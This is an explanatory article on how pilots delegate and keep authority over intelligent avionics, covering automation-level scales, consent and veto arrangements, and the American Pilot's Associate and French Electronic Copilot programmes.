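# Pilot authority over intelligent avionics: authorisation levels, engagement plans and pre-mission briefing

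## What a pilot delegates, and how

Intelligent avionics are aircraft systems that interpret a situation and then propose actions or carry them out, rather than only holding a course or a speed. Such a system may detect bad weather or a hostile radar ahead, plan a route around it and, if the pilot has allowed it, fly that route. American, French and British programmes developed such systems for military aircraft between the 1980s and the 2000s. Several aimed to build an associate system, or electronic crewmember, which works with the pilot as a second crew member would. By 2025 and 2026, the field also included uncrewed aircraft that accompany a crewed one and AI agents that fly fighters.

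A pilot who uses intelligent avionics delegates tasks to the system but keeps authority over them. Whether the pilot can still use that authority depends on how designers set up the delegation and on what the pilot decides before and during the flight.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Authority is the right to decide, responsibility for a task is the job of carrying it out, and accountability is having to answer for the result. Everyday speech and aviation law do not distinguish between the last two. The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a US regulation, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. "Responsible" here must mean answerable, because the rule makes no exception for when a co-pilot or an autopilot is flying.

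When an airliner descends on autopilot, the captain has authority over the descent and can change it or switch the autopilot off. The autopilot performs the descent but cannot be held accountable for it. If a software fault takes the aircraft below the height the captain selected, the captain must still answer for the flight, including how closely the crew watched the instruments, despite neither choosing that lower height nor flying to it. The manufacturer must answer too. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) makes the manufacturer responsible for providing systems that perform their intended function, and the pilot responsible for operating safely with those systems in the conditions of the day.

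A pilot who holds authority also needs the ability to use it. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relate human control to ability as well as to authority, responsibility and accountability. A sensible rule for designers is that people should be accountable only for decisions they had the authority to make, and should have that authority only where they have the information, skill and time to use it.

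### From holding a height to choosing a route

An autopilot that holds a height works with one number. The pilot selects 10,000 feet, for example, and the autopilot repeatedly compares the measured height with that figure and raises or lowers the nose to reduce the difference. The pilot has already decided what height to fly and can check the result on the altimeter.

A system that chooses a new route needs much more: a goal, a picture of the weather and terrain, a method of generating possible routes, and a rule for ranking them. The ranking rule contains a judgement about what matters, such as how much delay to accept for a smoother ride. Pilots used to make that judgement during the flight, but now somebody makes it beforehand, in the software or its settings. The pilot also can't tell from any single instrument reading whether the route is a good one.

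The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a paper from the office of the service's chief scientist, separates automation from autonomy along similar lines. Automation performs the specific actions its designers gave it, while autonomy can also respond to situations they did not program or anticipate. The difference is one of degree, though, and the paper also describes autonomy as "well-designed and highly capable automation".

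The FAA prefers to avoid the term "autonomous aircraft", because designers automate particular tasks, and the same aircraft may handle one task alone and leave another wholly to the pilot. It also advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant", which can mislead pilots about what a system can do. The programmes used the names "associate" and "electronic crewmember", which are poor choices by that standard.

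### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for describing who does what comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. Sheridan simplified the wording in 1992, and Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reprints that version. In paraphrase it runs:

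| Level | What the computer does | What the human can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does the whole task |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Approves or withholds approval |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a set time | Vetoes it within that time |
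| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the human on request | Asks |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the human if its own rules call for it | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything | Nothing |

At level 5 (consent), the system waits for the pilot's approval before acting. At level 6 (veto), it acts unless the pilot stops it. If the pilot doesn't respond, the system therefore acts only at level 6.

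Inagaki places the limit of human final authority between these two levels, and holds that level 6 and above break the principle that the human must have the last word. That seems too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. At level 6, a pilot with a minute and a clear display in which to stop an action has given up very little authority, while a pilot with half a second has given up almost all of it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human is told, not in who decides.

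Researchers have raised wider objections to scales of this sort, but cockpit designers found the idea useful. An authorisation level is a setting, usually one per task, that fixes whether the system may advise, act after consent, act unless stopped, or act freely; PACT, a British scheme, has six of them. The FAA sorts automated tasks differently, by whether the pilot must watch and whether the pilot could take over:

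- Assistive automation helps the pilot to perform the task.
- Supervised automation performs it while the pilot monitors.
- Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but may not work in all conditions, and the pilot does the task in the rest.
- Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of doing the task at all.

### Four stages of one task

A single level of automation for a whole task hides differences between its stages. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and proposed that designers choose a level for each stage.

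When an airliner has a line of thunderstorms ahead, its weather radar scans automatically, so gathering is near the top of the scale. Analysis is too, if software forecasts where the storms will be in twenty minutes and how much fuel each detour would burn. Deciding may be much lower, at level 3, with the display offering three routes and the pilot picking one. Acting is at level 5 because the autopilot flies the chosen route once the pilot presses a key to approve it. If the airline then changes one setting so that the system selects a single route and turns the aircraft after thirty seconds unless the pilot objects, deciding and acting both move to level 6, while the radar and the forecast work as before.

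High levels in the early stages affect the later ones, even when they look harmless. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during take-off. On some aircraft the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches, say, 400 feet, or until perhaps 25 seconds after it reaches V1, the take-off decision speed. The delay is probably wise, because it spares the crew a distraction at a bad moment, but it also means that a designer decided years earlier what the pilot needs to know. Similarly, software that discards a faint radar echo narrows the pilot's choice of routes before any route appears on the display.

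Experts have been most reluctant to hand over the decision stage. A US National Research Council committee, whose debate Inagaki recounts, concluded that new air traffic control systems should highly automate the gathering and analysis of information but leave most decisions to human controllers. The U.S. Air Force paper gives a reason that applies equally to cockpits. People find it easier to keep their situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next) when automation collects information or carries out actions than when it generates options or selects among them.

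Keeping the machine out of the acting stage can also be dangerous. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a ground-collision warning. They applied full thrust but did not retract the speed brake, panels that slow the aircraft, which they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract it automatically could have prevented the crash. The mechanism would have acted without an order, but in line with what the pilots were plainly trying to do.

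### How the pilot sets the limits

An authorisation level sets which actions a system may take, but not which of them it will choose. The system makes that choice using the pilot's priorities, which rank goals, such as survival over mission success or, on the airliner, fuel over punctuality. Two aircraft with the same software and authorisation levels but different priorities would fly round opposite ends of the storm.

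The pilot can also prepare engagement plans, which are sequences of actions against a threat or target. Each plan sets the conditions and authority for every step, so the system may carry out one step on its own but need consent for the next. In pre-mission specialisation, the crew adapts a general system to one flight before take-off by loading the flight's plans, known threats, priorities, limits and authorisation levels.

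Preparation saves the pilot effort in the air. The U.S. Air Force paper ranks control from coarse to fine: stating a goal, picking from a playbook of preset sequences, programming each task, and controlling by hand. Coarser control generally means less work. But when operators queue tasks in advance, their situation awareness falls, so the paper advises designers to avoid such queues or, failing that, to make special efforts to keep the operator engaged. This is a problem for pre-agreed plans, because a pilot who made an excellent decision at the briefing may have only a vague idea, two hours later, of which step the system has reached.

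In flight the pilot can intervene by changing a level, choosing another plan, cancelling an action or taking the controls. Automation is called adaptable when the human changes its level and adaptive when the system changes its own. Inagaki reviews experiments with mixed results on leaving this choice to people. In one, people managed a resource task more efficiently when they chose when to switch automation on. In others, leaving the choice to people was less beneficial when workload jumped abruptly, and tired people tended not to use the help available. The engineer William Rouse noticed in the 1980s that someone with enough attention to spare for instructing an aid could probably do the task without it.

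Intervention can also go wrong because the pilot does not know how to make it work. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R unintentionally triggered the autopilot's go-around mode, which abandons a landing and climbs. He knew which mode the autopilot was in and had the authority to overrule it, but he tried to land anyway by pushing the nose down without following the procedure that cancels the mode. The autopilot countered each push with a stronger command to climb, and the aircraft crashed.

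Even a pilot who knows the procedures may fail to step in. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice without properly checking it against other evidence. According to the U.S. Air Force paper, a faulty aid can make mistakes more likely, whereas aids that criticise a decision after the human has made it largely avoid the problem. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot believes that a system is in one mode while it is in another. The crew of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute at a typical approach speed, but the autopilot was following a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. Skill loss is the decline in a pilot's ability to do a task that automation usually does.

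Pressing an "accept" key does not prove that the pilot has understood the proposal, either. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had thirty Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents in which they had to approve or refuse what the automation proposed. Each descent contained a conflict, either between the goals in an air traffic clearance or between the clearance and the way the automation carried it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Time pressure made them worse at detecting conflicts.

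### When seconds remain

A pilot may not have time to consent. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below V1 and to continue if it is at or above V1. Near V1 the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and pull back the throttles. A system might detect the failure, propose to stop and wait for approval. If the pilot needs two seconds and only one remains, the aircraft continues the take-off, as it would have done had the pilot refused. If the system instead acts unless the pilot vetoes it, a pilot who has no time to object has in practice agreed.

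Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked out the probabilities for a car whose driver has not noticed that the vehicle in front is braking hard. Let *d* be the chance that the computer recognises the danger, *m* the chance that it correctly registers that the driver is not braking, and *r* the chance that the driver responds to a warning in time. Then

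P(accident avoided with a warning) = *d* × *m* × *r*

P(accident avoided with automatic braking) = *d* × *m*

With invented values of 0.95 for both *d* and *m* and 0.5 for *r*, the warning works 45 per cent of the time and automatic braking works 90 per cent of the time. A request for consent has the same weakness as the warning, because *r* becomes the chance that the pilot answers in time, which falls towards zero as the available time runs out.

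The calculation must also include false alarms, which are equally likely in both designs but do more harm when the machine acts on them. Needless braking risks a collision from behind, and a needless stop at high speed may take an aircraft off the end of the runway. Inagaki weighed such harms for take-off, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. In his model, the pilot should decide well below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should decide depends on the circumstances. A better display helps, such as one that reads "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", but in experiments decisions were still less accurate than when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

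Airline pilots mostly prefer consent, but they are more willing to accept a veto arrangement when time is short and workload is high. The U.S. Air Force paper proposes letting a system act without being asked when the pilot is unconscious, when there is no time to involve the pilot, or when disaster is imminent. It also recommends a clear display of what the system is doing and a manual override, and it reserves decisions on the use of weapons for humans. An override is of limited value when the pilot has only a second to act. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to blame an operator who formally held all the authority but had too little time to use it. A pilot's main chance to decide how such emergencies are handled is beforehand, when choosing which tasks will run under consent, which under veto, and how long the veto period will last.

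## The Pilot's Associate: setting a machine's autonomy before take-off

The Pilot's Associate was a research programme to build an associate system for single-seat fighters, meaning software that would analyse the aircraft and its surroundings and recommend actions in real time. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran it from 1986 to 1992, according to Cox's *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009). DARPA also used the programme to test technologies. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987), an early description, lists speech processing, knowledge-based software and parallel computing among them.

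When Air Force staff presented the idea in London and Swansea in 1987, both audiences asked whether the pilot would always be in charge, and why the aircraft would need a pilot at all. The American, British and German air forces then organised workshops for pilots, cockpit designers and AI specialists in 1988, 1990 and 1994. Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992) contains the 1990 papers. Taylor and Reising (1995) collected the 1994 papers in a later volume with the same main title.

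### From a threat to a plan

Lizza, Rouse, Small and Zenyuh described the system's six parts at the 1990 workshop. Situation assessment worked out what was happening outside the aircraft, and system status did the same for the aircraft itself. In *Pilot's Associate*, Banks and Lizza (1991) describe a tactics planner that responded to immediate threats and a mission planner that responded to their effects on the plan briefed before flight. A pilot-vehicle interface connected the pilot with the rest of the system, and an executive coordinated the other five parts. One team at the workshop thought the designers had since quietly dropped the separate executive.

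Suppose a hostile radar appears beside the planned route. Situation assessment identifies it. The planners look for a response, such as flying behind a ridge, and work out how the detour would affect fuel and arrival time. The interface then shows the pilot the proposal and the information needed to fly it.

Miller and Riley, engineers at Honeywell, explained in 1994 that the tactics planner and the interface each needed their own description of the same plan. The interface's version listed the information a pilot would need, and the interface used this list to manage the displays whenever the plan was active. Engineers had to keep the descriptions consistent, and adding a new tactical plan took them about a week. In a related Air Force project, software cut this to about an hour by learning plans from what pilots did in a simulator.

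The system also had to infer the pilot's intentions, because its designers did not want it to question a pilot during air combat. *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990) describes the plan-goal graph at the centre of the design, which linked a pilot's actions, or plans, to a mission goal. In the radar example, a descending turn towards the ridge would fit a plan to hide, which serves the goal of survival, but it might also fit a plan to return home because fuel was low. Pilots pursue several goals at once, and one of the 1990 teams reported that researchers did not yet understand how to deal with that.

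A wrong inference could affect authority as well as the displays. In Lizza and colleagues' design, the pilot could approve or reject a plan in three ways: explicitly, before the mission, or "implicitly by pilot action". If the system misread the turn, it could treat a plan the pilot had never considered as approved.

### Demonstrations without an aircraft

In the first phase, McDonnell Aircraft and Lockheed each led a team. Lockheed's system ran a short, realistic slice of a mission in Demonstration 2 and a more complicated mission, with a cockpit simulator, in Demonstration 3. Both times it ran about six times slower than real time. Even so, pilots had to do little to complete difficult missions. This led Lizza and colleagues to ask whether the aircraft needed a pilot, and they concluded that it generally did, because people and computers are better at different tasks.

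The second phase began in early 1990 and was to end with Demonstration 4, in which the system would fly full missions in real time on the kind of processors that aircraft carry. Geddes (1991) reports in *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* that the Lockheed team treated testing as part of design from the start. Lizza and colleagues expected a flight test within five to seven years. Miller and Riley believed the finished programme had produced the first working associate system, but noted in 1994 that no such system had yet been used extensively.

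The Pilot's Associate did not enter service, for several reasons. Edward Gliatti, who evaluated a NATO symposium for AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), found that systems for aiding pilots were still complex, ran only in laboratory simulations and lacked the real-time electronics an aircraft would need. He also wanted better ways to prove that they worked. Three years later a workshop group judged that a full electronic crewmember was still not technically feasible, cost too much and made pilots anxious. It suggested starting with a module that monitored the aircraft's health.

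Miller and Riley thought that, even with faster computers, it would be impossible to field one general associate that gave substantial help, because pilots' preferences and units' procedures differed so much. Squadrons would have to be able to modify the associate easily and keep changing its plans as tactics and equipment changed. The US Army took up the approach for helicopters in its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate.

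### A few settings for many tasks

Krobusek, Boys and Palko, at the 1988 workshop, proposed a way for the pilot to set the limits of such a system. They defined ten operational relationships between pilot and machine, which Hicks and Ross of British Aerospace reprinted in 1990. In paraphrase they are:

| Relationship | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing; the pilot performs the activity |
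| B | Perform a fairly simple activity automatically |
| C | Remind the pilot, if the pilot has asked for or authorised reminders |
| D | Remind the pilot |
| E | Prompt the pilot with information nobody requested |
| F | Perform the function, with the pilot's consent |
| G | Act only if various conditions are met |
| G1 | Act, and notify the pilot at the same time |
| G2 | Act, and notify the pilot when first convenient |
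| G3 | Act autonomously |

This scale distinguishes between telling the pilot at once and waiting for a convenient moment, which matters to someone flying low and fast. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it has no step that gives the pilot a fixed time to veto an action.

A fighter has so many subfunctions that nobody could set each of them in flight. With only twenty subfunctions, ten relationships would give 10²⁰ possible combinations. Krobusek and colleagues therefore proposed a small set of "levels of autonomy", each of which fixes the relationship for every subfunction. The pilot chooses a level, and all the individual settings follow. A simple invented set might look like this:

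| Subfunction | Transit | Low flying | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing sensors | G1 | G3 | G3 |
| Changing the route | E | F | F |
| Releasing flares | A | F | G1 |
| Releasing weapons | A | A | A |

The pilot could set or reset the level in flight as needs arose, or during mission planning for contingencies expected in advance. For example, a pilot might decide at the briefing to select "under attack" as soon as the aircraft crosses a certain line. But the pilot must remember what each level changes. A pilot who selects "under attack" to get help with the sensors also allows the system to release flares.

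Hicks and Ross tried the idea on eight British Aerospace test pilots with a combined 31,400 hours in fast jets. The pilots understood the relationships easily but did not want to change levels in the air, because they expected changes to come at the busiest moments and add to the confusion. They would accept at most a division of work fixed before flight, and they doubted that anyone would adjust it between missions, because that would mean learning another set of variables. The group was small, and Hicks and Ross thought that their long experience might have made these pilots more cautious than younger ones. Their objection still matters to the proposal, because a level is useful in flight only if the pilot knows which one is active and what it permits.

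The Pilot's Associate had a comparable tool, the Mission Support Tool. Before the flight, pilots used it to set defaults for whether they or the system would do various tasks at each stage. The system was also meant to take on tasks in flight according to the pilot's workload, within what the pilot had authorised. Lizza and colleagues admitted that the pilot might then not know who was responsible for what at a given moment, and left real-time testing to show whether pilots could tolerate this. They also expected squadrons or flights, rather than individual pilots, to do most of the tailoring, so a pilot might take off with authorisations that somebody else had chosen.

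### "Fix it" and implied consent

Emerson and Reising, of the US Air Force, distinguished two ways in which tasks could pass from the pilot to the machine during a flight. In the first, the pilot gives an order. When the machine reports a system failure, the pilot says "Fix it", and the machine takes care of all the details. Or the pilot names a new target, such as a particular railway bridge, and the machine handles navigation, threat avoidance, fuel and weapon selection.

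Orders like "Fix it" save a great deal of effort because they leave out the details. That is harmless when the repair is restarting a display, but pumping fuel between tanks may shift the aircraft's centre of gravity and change how it handles. The test pilots whom Hicks and Ross interviewed wanted to approve any automatic procedure that affected the aircraft's performance. Such orders therefore need a limit, agreed in advance, beyond which the machine must get the pilot's approval.

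The second way needs no order from the pilot. Emerson and Reising imagined several missiles approaching at once. The pilot sees one and manoeuvres hard to evade it, which takes up most or all of his attention. Without waiting for permission, the machine uses chaff, flares and electronic countermeasures against the others. They argued that the pilot has given "implied consent" because he and the machine have both accepted the mission's objectives and the general rules of operation.

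Human crews work this way. Zenyuh, Small, Hammer and Greenberg observed that experienced crews in two-seat tactical aircraft spoke to each other only about once every ten to fifteen seconds, and inferred that each had a model of the other that let them act without asking. But one team remarked at the 1990 workshop that crew members also communicate a great deal by gesture. A navigator who is unsure whether to act can glance at the pilot, but a pilot and a machine lack this channel, which the team called "high bandwidth".

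### What accepting a mission covers

A pilot who accepts a mission agrees to an objective and to rules of operation. Whether that agreement covers the release of flares depends on what the rules were and whether the pilot knew them. The case for consent is fairly strong in the missile example. Anyone who flies into defended airspace can foresee a missile attack, the aircraft carries countermeasures for that purpose, and hardly any pilot would object to their use against a missile about to hit.

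It is harder to argue that the pilot consented to the consequences. An aircraft carries a limited number of flares, so the machine may use up those that the pilot was saving for the way home. Flares are also visible at night, so a false alarm could give away an aircraft that nobody had seen. The pilot could have foreseen both risks in general, but probably did not think about them when accepting the mission. The argument for consent is stronger if the briefing covered the particular action, the condition that triggers it and a limit, such as keeping half of the flares in reserve. But that consent is hardly implied, because the pilot has authorised the action in advance.

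Aircrew opinion supports a similar distinction. The eight pilots in Hicks and Ross's study generally liked automatic defensive aids. Most would have let the aids act as long as the system told the pilot at once (relationship G1) and had a manual override, although they worried that an enemy could trick it. But all eight rejected a link from the defensive aids to the flight controls that would turn the aircraft away from a missile without warning. They would accept only an instruction, such as to break left. Their reasons included system error and the risk of injury, and Hicks and Ross judged the opposition strong enough to be a matter of principle.

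At British Aerospace, Davies later showed nine aircrew a prototype Mission Management Aid and asked them how much authority it should have for each task. They readily let it manage fuel and time. Almost all resisted giving it the same responsibility for the aircraft's position or for electronic warfare, and eight said it should change the route only when instructed. They were reacting to a scripted demonstration on a workstation, so their answers show what they would agree to at a desk, not necessarily in flight. The answers suggest that a designer cannot assume that pilots who delegate one kind of task will delegate another, even within a mission they have accepted as a whole.

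### Priorities as a control

Lieutenant Commander Llewellyn-Jones, a Royal Navy officer who spoke at the 1990 workshop about helicopters that hunt submarines, said that an expert system had to take account of the balance between risk to survival and mission achievement. The pilot's priorities set that balance. In the radar example, suppose that a planner has three options, with these invented chances:

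| Plan | Aircraft survives | Aircraft reaches the target in time |
|---|---|---|
| Fly straight on | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Detour behind the ridge | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Turn back | 0.99 | 0 |

If the pilot ranks mission success first, the planner chooses the direct route. If the pilot ranks survival first without qualification, the planner chooses to turn back, and by the same logic it would advise against taking off. A usable ranking therefore needs a threshold. The pilot might require at least a 0.95 chance of survival and ask for the best chance of mission success among the plans that meet that requirement, in which case the planner chooses the detour.

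Another method is to give survival a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and to score each plan:

score = *w* × chance of survival + (1 − *w*) × chance of reaching the target

Flying straight on then scores 0.80 + 0.10*w*, taking the detour 0.50 + 0.47*w*, and turning back 0.99*w*. The planner flies straight on if *w* is below about 0.81, takes the detour if *w* is between 0.81 and 0.96, and turns back if *w* is above 0.96.

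A priority lets the pilot influence decisions in situations that nobody foresaw, which a list of authorised actions cannot do. But the effect of a particular setting is hard to predict. Moving *w* from 0.75 to 0.80 changes nothing here, whereas moving it from 0.80 to 0.85 sends the aircraft round the ridge. Pilots would need to try their settings on sample situations before flight, and the Mission Support Tool let them experiment with tactics and ways of sharing tasks.

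The ranking also covers only the factors the planner takes into account, so a pilot who ranks survival first can still get a route through a thunderstorm if the planner ignores weather. Two of the nine aircrew in Davies's trial objected that the machine's new routes ignored things they would have considered themselves, such as the weather.

### No surprises, and aircrew in charge

By 1994 the aircrew at the workshops had a fairly consistent position. According to Taylor and Reising, they did not oppose an electronic crewmember as long as it never surprised them and they were always in charge. They did not want to become "tag along button pushers". At the end of the 1990 meeting, a sceptical British Tornado pilot had said he could see real value in such a system, for instance in guiding him home after an attack when he was low on fuel.

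A team at the 1990 workshop concluded, from the performance such systems would need, that "we cannot expect the pilot to be in control in all circumstances". It wanted policymakers as well as researchers to address this. Group Captain G. A. Miller, of the British Ministry of Defence, opened the 1994 workshop by arguing that aircrew had to command because computers could not match human ingenuity in unexpected situations. But he would let machines make routine decisions alone where mistakes were tolerable, and he warned that too much caution would overload the pilot.

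The Pilot's Associate designers wrote the demand into a set of "Principles of Interaction", which state that the pilot is in charge, the system behaves predictably, and the system monitors the pilot rather than the reverse. Controlling the system must also take less effort than it saves, so it can't ask for consent to every small step. As stated, the principles are too general for software to follow, since "the pilot is in charge" doesn't specify whether a program may release a flare.

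Zenyuh and colleagues proposed turning each principle into specific authorisations by adding detail in stages. They started with the rule that the system must never seize control from the pilot. Their first revision added an exception for saving the pilot's life. The next allowed the system to take over thrust or flight management only if the aircraft was about to hit the ground and the pilot could not recover. In the final version, the system may recover the aircraft and hold it straight and level if its present path and configuration make impact imminent and recovery would exceed the pilot's physical and cognitive abilities.

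The final version is much clearer than the original, but it permits what the original forbade, so a pilot who had read only the principle would be surprised when the system took over. It also leaves a gap, because software can calculate the path towards the ground but would have to estimate whether the pilot was able to recover. Zenyuh and colleagues had themselves argued against relying on estimates of a pilot's mental state, because the machine has no access to it and pilots said they would more readily accept help triggered by something they could observe.

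Their Hazard Monitor, a program that warned airline crews about their own mistakes, followed that advice more closely. In the United States, pilots change the pressure setting of their altimeters at 18,000 feet. The program checked the setting as the aircraft climbed or descended through that height, and it could draw attention to the altimeter or issue a warning at points 500 feet above and below. It needed only the height and the setting, and a pilot who had learned the rule could predict when the warning would come.

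## The French Electronic Copilot: advice only, built on mission preparation

The Copilote Electronique, or Electronic Copilot, was a French project to build an associate system for single-seat fighters. The system had less authority than the American Pilot's Associate, which could carry out tasks that the pilot had authorised before take-off or had seemed to approve by their actions. The French system would only propose decisions, which the pilot was free to refuse, so it did not need implied consent.

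The DGA, France's defence procurement agency, began the project in 1986 and hoped to put such systems into combat aircraft by about 2010, according to Joubert and colleagues in the 1994 workshop papers from Wright Laboratory. The aircraft manufacturer Dassault and CERMA, a French research centre for aerospace medicine, did much of the early research. Svenmarck and Dekker (2003), in *Decision support in fighter aircraft*, compared the French and American programmes. Both began with conventional expert systems and moved towards models of how pilots think, but they made different assumptions about what pilot expertise is. Svenmarck and Dekker used those assumptions to explain why the programmes offered pilots different kinds of help.

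### Why the system only proposes

In a paper for the 1990 workshop, published by Wright Laboratory, René Amalberti of CERMA and Gilles Champigneux of Dassault argued that software for tactical decisions should only propose solutions, and that the pilot must remain able to judge them. If a computer can always find the best solution, designers can connect it directly to the aircraft and leave the pilot out. Tactical software is not that reliable, because nobody can compute an answer to a complex combat situation and prove that it is right.

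To judge a proposal, the pilot has to understand how the system arrived at it. Otherwise the pilot may simply believe the machine, which Amalberti and Champigneux called "magic" behaviour. They wanted a "glass box", a system whose workings the user can see. At a minimum, this requires displays that a pilot can read without effort. A more demanding version also requires the system to reason in a way the pilot can follow, which restricts what it may recommend. For example, a route through four valleys is a poor recommendation if the pilot needs a minute to see why it is slightly safer than a route along one.

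In *Advances in Navigation Support Systems Based on Operational Pilot's Heuristics* (1990), Deblon, Guengant and colleagues limited the number of factors behind the system's advice mainly for urgent decisions. People under time pressure consider only one or two important factors, so the system's advice should rest on one or two as well. For decisions further ahead, the system can use the computer's ability to weigh many factors, as long as the pilot can quickly understand the result. The team modelled a single expert's style instead of combining several, because experts sometimes use opposite tactics. A pilot with a different style could still learn to predict a consistent system.

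The same team had a practical reason to keep the pilot involved. A pilot who has been supervising automation may need several seconds to take over, and at 600 knots an aircraft covers about 300 metres each second. But they also imagined an autopilot that the pilot could switch on for up to several minutes, to follow an agreed route while the pilot reconsidered the approach to the target. The system could thus only advise on decisions, but a pilot who had made one could still delegate the flying.

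### How pilots prepared and flew

CERMA and Dassault studied pilots in the field over four years before defining the system's architecture. The pilots flew reconnaissance missions to a target chosen in advance and returned by a different route, flying as fast and as low as possible to avoid detection. Deblon and colleagues describe the same type of mission in the Mirage F1CR, a single-seat reconnaissance aircraft. Their team collected pilots' expertise by interviewing them and analysing what they did in a simulator and on a real mission.

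The pilot started with an order that gave the target's position and the time to pass over it, and a briefing officer added the known threats and the position of the front lines. The pilot chose the approach to the target, worked out the rest of the route and entered the results into the aircraft's systems. Amalberti and Champigneux found that preparation took 50 to 65 minutes, slightly longer than the 45 to 60 minute flight.

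Experts and novices prepared different plans from the same order. Experts could navigate by small landmarks, so they had many to choose from. Novices looked for large ones, which limited their routes and made them longer overall. Over enemy territory, however, novices planned straighter routes with fewer waypoints because they were less able to judge the terrain relief. Both kinds of plan could produce an acceptable result.

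No pilot flew the plan exactly as drawn. Pilots changed the route, the timing or the height even when nothing had gone wrong, and less experienced pilots departed further from their plans. Because novices were afraid of taking off late, they sometimes drew a detour near the start that they could cut short to make up time. A system given only the drawn route would treat the short cut as an error.

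Just before the target, a radar threat forced every pilot off the planned route. The aircraft's guidance then showed the direct heading to the target, as it always did, regardless of tactics. Novices followed this heading, while experts ignored it for 10 to 30 seconds as they returned to their planned approach.

Amalberti and Champigneux did not report how many pilots they studied, so it is hard to know how general these differences are. But evidence of this kind is rare. *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, a later paper on trust in military aviation, also found too few studies of what French fighter pilots do and mentioned Amalberti's work as one of the few.

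### What preparation settles

Preparation lets the pilot solve problems on the ground that would be very hard to solve at 200 feet. By take-off, the pilot has dealt with many possible difficulties and imagined how the mission might vary. Preparation also fits the plan to the pilot's own ability. Amalberti and Champigneux attributed the differences between experts and novices mainly to metaknowledge, meaning what pilots know about their own competence. A novice who chooses a large lake as a landmark may be making a good decision, because a novice can find it.

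A squadron could save time on pre-mission specialisation by loading one expert's route into every aircraft, but some pilots would then have to find landmarks they would never have chosen. They would also miss the hour they spend thinking through what might go wrong. If software produces the plan, the pilot still needs time to examine and change it.

The system needs more than the finished route as well. Deblon and colleagues divided a mission into segments and gave their software several kinds of information about each one: its objective, the usual procedure, the conditions to meet before it starts, and the incidents that might occur. With this information, the software could deal with a problem in different ways:

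- If the pilot finds a navigation error early in a segment, the software inserts the correction at once.
- If a fuel check at the end of a busy segment gives a bad result, it moves the work to the next segment.
- If a new threat makes the target unreachable, it turns to a secondary target whose details are already in the plan.

At that stage, though, the team had only programmed ways to adapt an existing plan, and had left deeper replanning for later.

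### What a crew can load, and how it goes out of date

The table combines settings from the French, American and British programmes with some invented examples.

| What the crew loads | Example | How it can go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Route and timetable | Waypoints, and the time to cross the front line | A detour makes the aircraft late |
| Threats | The position and range of a radar | The enemy moves the radar |
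| Limits | The minimum fuel for the flight home | A headwind increases the fuel needed |
| Goals and priorities | A main target and a secondary one | Cloud covers the main target |
| Preferences | Favourite tactics and display layouts | The pilot is too busy for a detailed display |
| Authorisation levels | Permission to adjust speed without asking | The pilot gave permission with a quieter flight in mind |

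One outdated entry can affect much of the system's work. In the British Mission Management Aid, software first combined sensor reports into a picture of the outside world. It then added intelligence from a database loaded before the flight, ranked the threats, and used the mission's objectives to produce plans. If the database wrongly listed a missile site as inactive, the recommended plan could pass too close to it even if the sensors worked perfectly.

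A setting can also become wrong even if every loaded fact is still true. Deblon and colleagues observed a pilot who met an unexpected threat early in a mission and accelerated, which put him ahead of schedule. He knew he must not fly slowly, so he left his planned path to lengthen the route.

Suppose that this pilot had loaded the rule "adjust speed to arrive on time", with these invented figures. The target is 60 nautical miles away and the planned speed is 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, so the flight should take 7.5 minutes. The pilot flies the first 20 miles at 600 knots, which takes 2 minutes instead of 2.5. There are now 40 miles to go and 5.5 minutes in which to fly them:

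speed to arrive on time = 40 ÷ 5.5 = 7.27 miles a minute, or about 436 knots

The rule would therefore slow the aircraft to well below its planned speed just after it had met a threat. The pilot can instead fly at 480 knots and add 4 miles to the route, since the aircraft covers 44 miles in the 5.5 minutes available at 8 miles a minute. Slowing down was a sensible way to lose half a minute when the mission was briefed. The target and arrival time are the same, but the pilot now has a reason to avoid flying slowly.

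The consequence depends on the authorisation level. An advice-only system suggests 436 knots and the pilot ignores it, but a system with permission to adjust the speed closes the throttle, and the pilot has to notice and stop it. The crew could reduce the risk by adding a condition to the rule, such as "unless a threat is near", but someone has to think of it at the briefing. The British Cognitive Cockpit later put conditions of this sort into contracts agreed before flight.

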